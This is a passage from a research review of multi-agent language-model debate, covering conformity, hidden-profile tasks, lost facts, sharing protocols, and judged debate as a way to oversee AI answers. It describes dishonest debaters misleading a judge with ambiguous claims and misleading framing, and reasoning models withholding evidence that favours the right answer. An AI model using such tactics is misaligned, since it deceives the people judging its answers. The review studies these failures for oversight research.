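The two controlled studies had somewhat different results on accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna found debate worse than second looks in several cases, while Batra and colleagues found it about equal or better. The studies used different models, numbers of copies and lengths of shared reasoning, any of which could explain the difference. Both tested only models with roughly ten billion parameters or fewer. Larger and newer models may change their answers less readily, as Qian's did on questions without a right answer.

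### Hidden profiles: when sharing too little is the problem

In all these debates, every debater had the same question and the same facts. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups whose members held different facts. In a *hidden profile* task, the facts that everyone knows favor a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only if its members pool the other facts each of them holds. Groups of people often fail because they rely on the facts they all know and look for support for the option they already prefer.

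*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* describes such a task for a hiring panel of five models. Each finding favors one of two candidates, all findings count equally, and the stronger candidate is the one with more findings overall. The table shows a version in which no panelist alone can identify the stronger candidate.

| Evidence | Findings for the stronger candidate | Findings for the weaker candidate |
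|---|---|---|
| The briefing everyone reads | 1 | 3 |
| One panelist's private notes | 2 | 1 |
| The briefing and one panelist's notes | 3 | 4 |
| The briefing and all five panelists' notes | 11 | 8 |

If all five panelists count correctly, they will all choose the weaker candidate, and the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Rechecking can't help, because nobody has made a mistake, and sharing only answers would show each panelist four more votes for the wrong candidate. But if a panelist learns two more findings in favor of the stronger candidate, its count becomes five to four in that candidate's favor, and it should switch.

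In the same hidden-profile task, all the debaters can reason perfectly in a blind first round and still agree on the wrong answer. A designer who relies on disagreement as a sign of possible error could therefore miss the mistake.

### When discussion can overturn a wrong majority

In other versions of the hiring task, up to three panelists have enough evidence to find the right answer on their own. The study models mathematically whether a few such debaters can persuade a group in which nearly everyone else is wrong.

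In each round, a debater that is right but sees a wrong majority states the majority's answer with probability $c$, the *withholding rate*. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability $a$. The group therefore loses a share $ca$ of its right debaters in this way. With probability $1-c$, the debater states its own answer, and this visible dissent leads debaters to reconsider. Let $\gamma$ be the net rate at which reconsidering moves debaters toward the right answer, after subtracting moves in the other direction. In each round, the number of right debaters then changes by the factor

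$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The right minority grows if this factor is greater than one, which happens when

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

If $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the critical rate $c^*$ is about 0.55. With these values, if debaters withhold dissent 40 percent of the time, the minority with the right answer initially grows by 16 percent per round. If they withhold it 70 percent of the time, that minority shrinks by 17 percent per round.

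Below the critical rate, discussion can overturn a wrong majority, which a vote on the first answers can never do. Above it, the outcome depends on how many debaters were right at the start. The condition also requires $\gamma$ to be positive. If visible dissent misleads debaters as often as it corrects them, speaking up doesn't help. The model therefore relies on the same advantage for the truth as the more optimistic theories of debate.

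#### Tests of the model

The researchers tested nine models on the hiring task and compared their public recommendations with their private answers. Findings that a model disclosed went onto a board that everyone could read. The researchers told some groups to state their honest answer, told others that the team valued agreement, and gave the rest no instruction. The more a group's withholding rate exceeded its critical rate, the less it gained over a vote on the first answers. The pattern also appeared in another hidden-profile benchmark and in a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly in questions that required several steps of document search.

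To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed what four of the models told each other. When they replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When they replaced public answers with private ones, the gain increased only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models had little dissent to reveal because they already gave the same answers in public and in private.

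The study has no second-look control, but this matters less in a hidden profile than in ordinary debates. A more serious problem is that "withholding" includes cases where a debater may have had good reason to change its answer. In models that reason before answering, the evidence on the board supported the majority in most rounds counted as withholding, and the debater's private answer had moved to the majority too.

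The model also predicts too few recoveries from a wrong majority. The recoveries it misses occurred when hidden findings reached the board. The equations track only whether debaters' answers are right, so they cannot represent a fact that changes someone's mind. Stating a dissenting answer can help, but sharing the evidence behind it can help even when nobody yet has the right answer.

Reasoning models tended to share evidence that supported their own choice and withhold evidence that favored the correct candidate. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence more often and, although it was worse at using it, gained more from discussion overall. When the researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting in six models, all six gained more from discussion. A more capable debater is therefore not necessarily better at telling others what they need to know.

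### How facts disappear from a discussion

The hiring panel's board keeps every disclosed finding in view. Ordinary full sharing has no such record, so a fact reaches the next round only if someone repeats it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many facts survive from round to round, using a method called DELIBTRACE.

The study used 710 moral dilemmas from an online forum and 1,044 contested issues from news articles. For each one, GPT-5 divided the background into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change a reader's judgment. Each debater received some of the facts and an assigned position on a yes-or-no question, and the debaters then discussed the question for three rounds. After each round, a language model checked which facts the debaters' latest responses still contained. The table gives the share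 of critical facts that at least one debater still mentioned after three rounds of full sharing.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Nearly all of these facts had appeared in at least one debater's response before the discussion. Wan and colleagues also ran a control without interaction for GPT-4.1. On the news issues, the model lost 19.2 percent of critical facts when it worked alone for three rounds and 67.8 percent under full sharing, so most of the loss came with the exchange of answers.

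Limiting which responses each debater could read didn't prevent this. The largest losses, about 72 percent, occurred when GPT-4.1's responses were passed along a chain or through a branching tree instead of going to every debater. For all three models, full sharing preserved slightly more critical facts on the news issues than either of these layouts.

A debater may still take into account a fact it no longer mentions. Some condensation is also useful, and people agreed only moderately on which facts were critical. But the facts that debaters kept tended to be more general than those they dropped. When GPT-5 tried to reconstruct an issue from all the facts that any debater still mentioned, it judged the result misleading in 58.4 percent of the news cases and 64.5 percent of the moral dilemmas.

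The losses may affect decisions too. Wan and colleagues selected moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts, then gave them to a group to discuss. The group got about a fifth of them wrong. Because the single model had judged every case correctly, discussion could only lower accuracy in this test, so the result doesn't show whether discussion is worse on average.

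Telling debaters to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but preserved few additional facts, so debates need separate measures to preserve disagreement and information. Wan and colleagues also tried a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, which retained 59.8 percent of the critical facts on the news issues. They suggest that using different models slows the loss. However, the all-Gemini and all-Qwen groups each retained more than the mixed group, which may have done better than the all-GPT-4.1 group only because it included two models that repeat more facts.

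False statements can spread easily even though true ones get lost. When one debater in a GPT-4.1 group received misinformation as its evidence, 58.9 percent of the group's final outputs contained it. GPT-4.1 had recognized all of these statements as false when it had the complete article.

### Debaters with the same facts and debaters with different ones

When debaters have the same information, full sharing seems to add little beyond what they gain by thinking again, and it makes their mistakes more alike. Tasks such as Wu and colleagues' puzzles may be an exception, because a peer can point out a step that the debater can check. But we can't tell from those results whether sharing helped more than thinking again would have, because there was no control in which debaters reconsidered their answers alone.

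Debaters with different facts can't correct each other's errors unless they see each other's facts. Sharing whole answers is a poor way to pass facts on, because debaters repeat only some of them and drop more each round. A designer can instead keep the evidence on a shared record that later responses can't shorten. The record doesn't have to include the debaters' conclusions, so the designer can decide separately when, if ever, debaters see each other's answers.

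## Trials of debates that delay, limit or reshape what is shared

To help debaters inform each other without simply giving in, a designer can change when they see each other's work, how much they see, or what form it takes. Researchers have tried all three, usually comparing the new protocol with plain debate. That comparison can mislead. A vote or a second look often does as well as plain debate with less text, so a protocol that improves on plain debate may still be worse than not debating.

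### Delaying the first look

*When Order Matters* measured how much speaking order affects a sequential debate. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything said so far. The group's answer was the majority of their final answers.

The researchers ran ten pairings of models on 798 exam questions, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last. They measured influence on the questions where the two sides gave different answers when working alone and the debate ended with one of those answers. The debate ended with the stronger model's answer in 79.8 percent of these cases when that model spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last. This advantage of early speakers is called *first-speaker bias*.

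Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8 percent when the stronger model spoke first to 66.4 percent when it spoke last. The disputes made up about 45 percent of all questions, so speaking order changed which side won on roughly one question in ten. On some of those questions the weaker models were right, and on others both sides were wrong.

Giving the better debater more influence did not always help either. When the stronger model spoke last, a prompt that made it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Making the weaker models more agreeable raised the stronger model's influence by 3.8 points but did not change accuracy. Using both prompts gave the stronger model more influence than the first prompt alone, but accuracy was lower (67.2 against 68.1 percent). Apparently, the weaker models made fewer useful contributions when they were prompted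 to be more agreeable.

Debate in either order was more accurate than a single answer from the stronger model, which was right 62.3 percent of the time. But each debate took twelve messages, so a fair control would sample twelve answers from the stronger model and take the most common one. Without that control, we can compare the two orders but can't tell whether either is worth the extra computation.

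#### Drafting alone

A blind first round stops the first speaker from shaping everyone else's first answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to add one. In their default debate, three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model played different experts and spoke in turn. The researchers noticed that later speakers often polished the first speaker's answer instead of proposing their own.

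In *all-agents drafting*, every debater writes a solution before reading anyone else's, and the debate then continues as usual. *Collective improvement* keeps the debaters apart for longer:

1. Each debater drafts a solution alone.
2. In each later round, each debater sees the solutions from the previous round and writes a new one. The debaters never talk to each other directly.
3. The debaters vote on the solutions.

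Kaesberg and colleagues tested both on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They also tried prompting debaters to be critical, and having them share their reasoning but not their final answers.

| Protocol | Similarity of final answers | Change in accuracy from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default sequential debate | 0.888 | |
| All-agents drafting | 0.870 | +3.3 points |
| Collective improvement | 0.845 | +7.4 points |
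| Critical prompt | 0.843 | +1.1 points |
| Reasoning without answers | 0.916 | −6.4 points |

Collective improvement closely resembles the standard method for consensus debate. Its gain may therefore reflect the weakness of the sequential default more than any benefit of restricting what debaters share. It also beat a single step-by-step answer by 10.2 points, but that is a weak control because a vote on the first drafts might have produced much of the same gain.

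Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more diverse answers, but the critical prompt made answers just as diverse as collective improvement did and hardly raised accuracy. To help, disagreement has to come from debaters reasoning differently, and a prompt that demands objections may only make them say different things.

When debaters shared their reasoning without their answers, accuracy fell to 51.9 percent, little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, and the debaters' answers became more alike. This suggests that hiding conclusions is not a reliable way to remove social pressure. Readers can often infer the answer from the reasons, as in the coat example. Kaesberg and colleagues also suspect that forcing debaters into a restrictive style made the discussion worse.

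#### Same-round or previous-round messages

Even when debaters write their first answers without seeing each other's, a designer must choose whether they then read messages from the current round or only from the previous one. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared these options using three small and medium-sized models. The models forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation, with two rounds per debate and five runs per event.

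The agreement score in the table is the proportion by which the forecasts' spread shrank between the two rounds. The diversity score measures how much the debaters' vocabulary differed.

| What a debater reads | Agreement | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No peer messages | 0.325 | 0.717 |
| The previous round | 0.359 | 0.640 |
| Earlier messages in the current round | 0.434 | 0.663 |
| The previous round, with a judge that favors high-rated speakers and silences the lowest-rated | 0.647 | 0.639 |

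Only the last protocol produced clearly more agreement than no interaction. Part of the agreement without interaction is an artifact. The score counts any increase in spread as zero, so random changes would produce a positive average even if they widened the spread as often as they narrowed it. The judge's protocol may also have an artificial advantage, because silencing the lowest-rated debater can remove an outlying forecast without changing anyone's mind.

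Zargari Marandi recommends the judge's protocol when consensus is the goal. But the study did not measure the forecasts' accuracy, so it cannot show whether the debaters became better informed. It does show that controlling who speaks can produce much more agreement without giving the debaters any new information.

### Limiting how much debaters read

#### One sentence at a time

A long message can build an elaborate argument on a mistake in its first sentence before anyone can object. Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, let debaters interrupt:

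1. Each debater sees everyone's first answer and reasons.
2. Each debater who isn't speaking privately records its current answer, whether it wants to speak, and how urgent that is on a scale from 0 to 9.
3. The debater with the most urgent request writes a message, and a program reveals one sentence of it.
4. The others update their private records. If one of them interrupts, the program discards the rest of the message.
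5. After 500 tokens of public text, the majority of the current answers wins. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,000 exam questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each of the three debaters started with a stored answer, assigned so that one or two of the three answers were wrong.

| Protocol | Accuracy with two debaters wrong | Accuracy with one debater wrong |
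|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, whole messages | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent speaker, whole messages | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Most urgent speaker, one sentence at a time | 49.5% | 79.2% |
| Vote on the first answers | 0% | 100% |

The last row follows from the design of the test. When only one debater starts out wrong, a vote is always right, and even the best form of debate loses about a fifth of those questions. When two start out wrong, a vote is always wrong, and debate recovers up to half. Whether debate is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the majority is right in a two-to-one split. If that share is $m$, sentence-by-sentence debate beats the vote when

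$$49.5(1-m) + 79.2m > 100m,$$

which means when $m$ is below about 70 percent. For the fixed-order debate, the limit is about 54 percent. For the independent debaters in the earlier calculation, who are each right 70 percent of the time, $m$ is exactly 70 percent, so interruption would turn a clearly harmful exchange into one that neither gains nor loses.

About half of the improvement over the fixed order came from choosing speakers by urgency, and the other half came with sentence-by-sentence disclosure. The fixed order was also easy to beat, because it always let a wrong debater speak first. The conditions used equal amounts of public text but not equal computation. Debaters who privately reconsider after every sentence do so many more times than debaters who wait for whole messages, and the extra reconsideration could account for some of the gain.

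Interruptions helped more often than they hurt. When two debaters started out wrong, a correct interrupter won over at least one listener in 15.2 percent of interruptions, while a wrong one misled a listener in 7.1 percent. Late in the debate, interruptions sometimes hurt more often than they helped. Kimura and colleagues suggest that interruptions made when little text remains may unsettle the group without leaving time for a reply.

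#### Hiding doubtful answers

*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* tests a filter that works as follows:

1. Three copies of a model answer blind.
2. The model rates each response as right, wrong or uncertain, and a program removes the ones it considers wrong. In another version, the program keeps only the response with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising the model finds its own text.
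3. The debaters read what remains and answer again, and the majority wins.

The researchers compared this with plain debate and with a vote among six independent answers, as many as three debaters give in two rounds. The vote usually used about half as much text as plain debate because no debater had to read another's answer. Rating the responses used 13 to 66 percent more text than plain debate, while the perplexity version used about a third less in most tests. These are the results on grade-school math.

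| Model | Vote of six | Plain debate | Model's own ratings | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but on harder tests masking sometimes clearly beat plain debate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the perplexity filter raised accuracy on competition problems from 71.2 to 80.2 percent. A vote of six still did better, at 82.0 percent, and it beat masking on most tests with both math-specialized models.

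The filter also works worst on hard problems, where debaters need it most. When Qwen2.5-7B rated the responses, it caught every wrong one on 71.4 percent of grade-school problems but on no more than 6.7 percent of problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school competition. A model that makes many mistakes on a problem probably can't reliably recognize wrong solutions to it.

#### Choosing which peers to read

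Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, avoid asking a model which answers are right. Their system, DEAR, uses the pattern of agreement in the group instead:

1. After each round, a program measures how similar each pair of debaters' conclusions and reasoning are.
2. A small trained network uses these scores to choose which peers each debater will read next.
3. A second network adjusts how random each debater's next response will be.
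4. After the last round, the group's final answer is scored.

The researchers trained the two networks by rewarding correct final answers and left the language models unchanged. They trained the system on easier math and science questions, then tested it on similar and harder ones. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over four math tests and four question-answering tests.

| Method | Math accuracy | Tokens per math problem | Question-answering accuracy | Tokens per question |
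|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small majority vote | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote of 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Plain debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Perplexity masking | 65.1% | 21,900 | 67.7% | 14,000 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

DEAR beat a vote that used more text, the strongest evidence here that restricted sharing can be worth the text it uses. Masking roughly matched the small vote but used more than four times as much text.

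The comparison still favors DEAR in one respect, because its networks were trained on problems with known answers and the votes involved no such training. A designer without an answer key for similar problems couldn't train the networks this way. Some of the gain may also come from the second network, which changes how the debaters write rather than what they read. But removing the selection network hurt results the most, whether the debaters then read all their peers' answers or none.

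### Changing the form of the message

#### A note about one debater's reasoning

Full sharing leaves each debater to work out which parts of its peers' answers bear on its own mistake. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, add a step in which debaters write directly to each other. Their protocol, TrueMAD, withholds nothing:

1. Four debaters answer blind, then see each other's full responses.
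2. Each debater writes a separate note to each of the others about that debater's reasoning. The note can support it, correct an error, fill a gap or ask a question.
3. Each debater revises its answer using the full responses and the three notes addressed to it.
4. The debaters repeat this until they have each written five responses, and the majority wins.

To test whether the extra text alone explained any gain, the researchers replaced the notes with an equal number of general comments on the group's answers, or with each debater's critiques of its own work. The debaters still read each other's full responses in both controls. The table shows the debaters' average final accuracy with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

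| Protocol | Competition math | Graduate-level science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 23.1% | 52.8% | 77.2% |
| Plain debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate with general comments | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Debate with self-critiques | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| TrueMAD | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

TrueMAD's average lead was 2.6 points over general comments and 3.2 points over self-critiques. Compared with plain debate, the groups' votes improved about as much as the average debater did. Each condition started from a fresh set of first answers, so chance differences between those sets could account for part of the lead. One debate requires 20 responses and 48 notes. A vote using the same amount of compute could draw on dozens of independent answers, and these comparisons don't show that TrueMAD would beat it.

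Bao and colleagues also divided the chance that a wrong debater corrects itself by the chance that a right one abandons its answer. On competition math, this ratio was 0.85 in plain debate and 1.96 with the notes. A ratio below one means that right answers were easier to dislodge than wrong ones, yet plain debate still raised accuracy. The formula for harmful and beneficial adoption explains why. If a share $c$ of answers is right, and $b$ and $h$ are the chances of a correction and of a loss, a round raises average accuracy only when

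$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The ratio has to exceed only 0.3 when 23 percent of answers are right, but it has to exceed 1 at 50 percent, 4 at 80 percent and 9 at 90 percent. This threshold is therefore easier to exceed on problems that models usually get wrong than on those they usually get right.

#### A named ground for every claim

Debaters can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three models that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat, but each describe a different way for the drug to work. To make debaters engage with each other's reasons, Wang and Yang set these rules:

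1. Each step of a debater's reasoning must state a claim and name a ground for it, such as a medical fact, a mechanism or a guideline.
2. After reading the others, a debater must agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim. To disagree, it must name a ground of its own.
3. A debater may change its answer only if it sees a better ground or finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

The trial tested the rules on about 1,000 medical questions with three copies of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a smaller sample with a Llama model. It compared one round of debate under these rules with one round of plain debate and with an independent vote.

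Debaters who agreed on an answer gave much more similar reasons under the rules than in plain debate. On the more open-ended set of questions, the share of steps in experts' explanations that the debaters covered was 8.6 percentage points lower in plain debate than in independent answers. The rules recovered 5.4 of those points. Debaters also contradicted each other more visibly under the rules, perhaps because a named reason is easier to contradict than a vague remark.

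Plain debate left accuracy almost unchanged, and the new rules lowered it by 2.4 points for Qwen and 6 points for Llama, although these differences could be due to chance. The third rule resembles the warning that Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, and that warning suppressed good changes as well as bad ones. Requiring a ground makes an argument easier to check but doesn't make it correct, because a debater can name a real medical fact that doesn't support its conclusion. Wang and Yang present the rules as a tool for auditing a debate's reasoning and don't claim that the rules raise accuracy.

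#### Answers without names

Choi, Zhu and Li's anonymous debates follow the standard format but omit the name labels. Omitting them nearly eliminated the gap between conformity and obstinacy in a 32-billion-parameter model.

Their model of belief shows what that gap measures. In the neutral model of debate, each answer that a debater reads adds one to the weight of that option. In the author-weighted version, a debater's own answer adds $w_{\text{own}}$ and a peer's adds $w_{\text{peer}}$. Suppose two identical debaters disagree, one having answered X and the other Y. They start with weights $a_X$ and $a_Y$ on those answers, out of a total of $s$. For the debater who answered X, the chance of switching to Y minus the chance of repeating X is

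$$\frac{a_Y - a_X + w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}}}{s + w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{peer}}}.$$

For the other debater, $a_X$ and $a_Y$ trade places. Averaging over the two cancels them out and leaves

$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}}}{s + w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{peer}}}.$$

The gap is therefore zero when debaters give equal weight to their own and their peers' answers. The 32-billion-parameter model had a gap of 0.608 with labels. Since $s$ cannot be negative, this implies a peer's answer counted at least 4.1 times as much as the debater's own.

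Removing names is easy, but the model gives no reason to expect it to raise accuracy. If all the debaters are equally likely to be right, shifting weight from one debater's answer to another's doesn't change the expected accuracy. Removing names can also hide useful information. In a group with one strong and two weak models, a reader who knows which answer came from the strong model has good reason to give it more weight.

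The direction of the bias also varies. Batra and colleagues found that models favored text labeled as their own, while Choi, Zhu and Li mostly found a bias toward peers. A designer should measure the bias in the model being used before assuming that labels make debaters give in to their peers.

### Would a staged schedule work?

These trials suggest combining several restrictions in a schedule that releases the most persuasive material last:

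1. Each debater answers blind, and the program stores the answers.
2. Each debater sees its peers' bare answers or a short critique of its own reasoning, and revises.
3. Each debater sees its peers' full responses and revises once more.

The Delphi method follows a similar order. None of the trials described here tests the whole schedule, so the case for it depends on evidence about its parts.

The blind stage has the strongest support. It involves no persuasion, prevents first-speaker bias in the first answers, and leaves a record of disagreement that later rounds can't erase. Its main drawback is that it requires one response from each debater, which a vote would require anyway.

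Bare answers are a poor choice for the second stage. They mainly show debaters how many peers chose each option, which the program can already count from the stored answers. Seeing the count adds pressure to follow the majority. In Hao and colleagues' adjusted comparison, beneficial adoption after bare answers was only 1.4 times as common as harmful adoption. A designer could still alert debaters to a possible error by asking them to recheck whenever the blind answers differ, without revealing who chose what.

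Unlike a count, a critique can identify a particular step to check. TrueMAD's notes more than doubled the ratio of corrections to losses on competition math, but its debaters also saw full responses. Gong and colleagues' most useful message also pointed to the exact error, but they needed the right answer to write it.

A debater must read a peer's reasoning to write a useful critique of it, so a stage in which debaters criticize each other exposes them to each other's full answers. A designer could avoid this by giving the task to separate critics that don't vote, much as Kim and Khashabi had another model write their critiques. That takes more compute, and critics built from the same model may share the debaters' mistakes.

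The last stage can supply a complete calculation or a missing fact that a short critique leaves out, but it also brings back every persuasive but false argument. In Hao and colleagues' comparison, adding reasons slightly lowered the ratio of beneficial to harmful adoption, to 1.3. More material can also make a reader less critical. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked models whether to accept a debate's final answer, showing them the whole discussion reduced the rate of challenges by 10 percent overall and by 60 percent on yes-or-no questions. This drop didn't necessarily make the results worse, since the alternatives the models proposed were no better on average.

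Full sharing in the last stage is harder to justify when the earlier stages have worked, because fewer debaters are left to correct and more could be misled. If the earlier stages raise accuracy from 50 to 80 percent, full sharing has to be four times as likely to correct a wrong debater as to mislead a right one. At the start, the two would only have had to be equally likely. A designer could therefore reserve full sharing for questions that still divide the debaters, where average accuracy is lower and so is the required ratio. Even on those questions, full sharing did not improve the group's vote over a second look in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

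A direct test would start every condition from the same blind answers. One set of debates would follow the schedule, another would share everything immediately, and a third would reverse the order of the stages to show whether order matters or only the total amount shared. The researchers would also need a control group that reconsiders its answers the same number of times, and a vote that uses the same amount of text. Besides accuracy, they should report how many wrong answers were corrected, how many correct answers were lost, and how often debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer after each stage, because a schedule could slow convergence without changing the final answers.

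### Filters also block good corrections

Any protocol that withholds part of the debate may withhold the message that would have corrected the reader, and a designer who doesn't know the answer can't tell in advance which message that is.

Debaters sometimes did worse in these trials when they saw less of each other's answers. Masking lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on grade-school math from 91.8 to 89.0 percent, and DEAR did worse when its debaters read none of their peers' answers. When a debater interrupts in Kimura and colleagues' protocol, the program permanently discards the sentences it hasn't yet revealed, including any correct ones.

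The theory behind masking leaves this cost out. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* assumes that a debater who reads $N$ wrong responses is right in the next round with probability

$$e^{-\alpha N},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how easily wrong responses mislead it. Right responses don't appear in the formula, so removing them does no harm. A debater that read nothing would always be right. Under that assumption, filtering can only help.

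A filter can block helpful messages as well as harmful ones. Suppose half of the debaters are right, and an unfiltered exchange corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones and misleads 30 percent of the right ones. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. A filter that blocks half of the helpful messages and half of the harmful ones cuts this gain to 2.5 points. If the two rates were swapped, the exchange would lower accuracy by 5 points, and the same filter would cut the loss to 2.5. So a filter that can't tell good messages from bad ones still helps when the exchange does more harm than good, although sharing nothing would then help more.

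A filter has to be selective to improve a useful exchange, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. In the first example, a filter that blocks 60 percent of the harmful messages and 20 percent of the helpful ones raises the gain from 5 points to 10. DEAR's results suggest that training can make a filter this selective, while the masking results show that a model's own judgment often isn't.

Delaying a message avoids some of the problem, because a correction can still work even in the last stage. But it may arrive after the debaters have settled on a wrong answer, or after the only debater who was right has given in. Adding a targeted note, as TrueMAD does, blocks no messages, but it leaves all the persuasive errors in view.

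The objection is strongest when debaters hold different facts, since a filter based on similarity or confidence could easily remove a decisive finding because it is unusual. Evidence can bypass the filter through a shared record, but this requires separating evidence from argument, which is easier for a database entry or a test result than for a paragraph of reasoning.

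## What debaters see of each other when a judge decides

When a debater gives in during a consensus debate, its disagreement disappears from the final vote. A judged debate gives debaters a reason to keep their answers, because each is rewarded for winning. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters answer a question and then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

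Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had responded to Bali by changing her answer to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bob had already beaten her first answer. They acknowledge that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other.

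Debaters in this game choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many later experiments assign each debater one of two answers, so they can't switch. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that debaters trained to be truthful might still drift toward a shared position and express it in different words. To prevent this, its researchers required each debater's arguments to fit a general view of the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

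### Why a debater needs to read its opponent

Assigning sides keeps the debaters disagreeing, but the judge still has to decide who is right. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, using prime numbers as an example. Suppose a debater gives a wrong count of the primes up to a million and must also give a count for each half of that range. At least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent points to that half, the debater gives counts for each half of it, and after about 20 such steps they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

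A debater can expose an opponent's lie only if it can read each claim before answering it. Hiding the debaters' arguments from each other would protect their independence, but it would also prevent them from exposing lies.

The method can fail when a claim has two meanings. Suppose a debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent attacks the second claim, the debater says "between" includes 5, so 5 and 7 both count. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater says "between" excludes 5. Each reply can sound reasonable to a judge who looks at only one part of the argument.

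*Cross-examination* addresses this problem by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy knows everything the debater had read and written by then but nothing that came later, so it can't choose the definition that best fits the current attack. The opponent attacks the claim that there are two such primes if the copy says that "between" excludes 5, and attacks the sum if it says that 5 is included. The opponent can also question several copies that can't communicate and show the judge any contradiction between their answers.

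A program can copy a model at any point, but people playing the debaters need a substitute for the copy, such as a teammate who leaves the room before the debate begins. Cross-examination doesn't help if an argument is so long that neither debater can find its flaw, because the honest debater doesn't know what to ask.

### What debaters could see in earlier experiments

In early trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater who spoke first could frame the question misleadingly and then fill in that framing with individually true statements, which the honest debater struggled to rebut. This resembles the first-speaker bias in consensus debates, and it gave designers a reason to have both sides open at the same time.

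In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, then replied in turn. The judge had to answer a question about a story that only the debaters could read, and several later experiments with AI debaters used the same kind of task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sequential replies with three rounds of simultaneous turns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used two simultaneous turns.

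Anthropic went further in 2023 and never let its debaters see each other's arguments. In its earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so it asked each debater for one opening statement that answered the most obvious objections in advance. The reward still depended on the opponent, because the winning argument's reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument's penalty was the same amount.

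| Experiment | What a debater reads before its first argument | What it reads later |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Nothing from the opponent | Everything said so far |
| Khan and colleagues | Nothing from the opponent | Earlier rounds only |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* | Nothing from the opponent | Both opening arguments |
| Anthropic | Nothing from the opponent | No later turns |

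These experiments used different models and judges, so comparing their accuracy can't show which rule works best.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) directly compared simultaneous and sequential turns by running the same debates both ways. It measured how much more the judge believed a debater when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. Converted to probabilities, this gap was 69 percentage points for both kinds of two-turn debate. With four turns, it was 71 points for simultaneous debate and 68 for sequential debate. None of these results differed significantly. A judge that heard no arguments favored the right answer by 62 points.

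The test used only 100 grade-school math questions and one small judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge could already solve most of the problems, which left little room for turn order to matter. Sudhir and colleagues add that the original theory of debate predicts a benefit from extra turns only on harder problems. Turn order may still bias a judge in other settings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* used simultaneous turns because earlier research had found that sequential turns could favor the second speaker.

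### What reading the opponent adds

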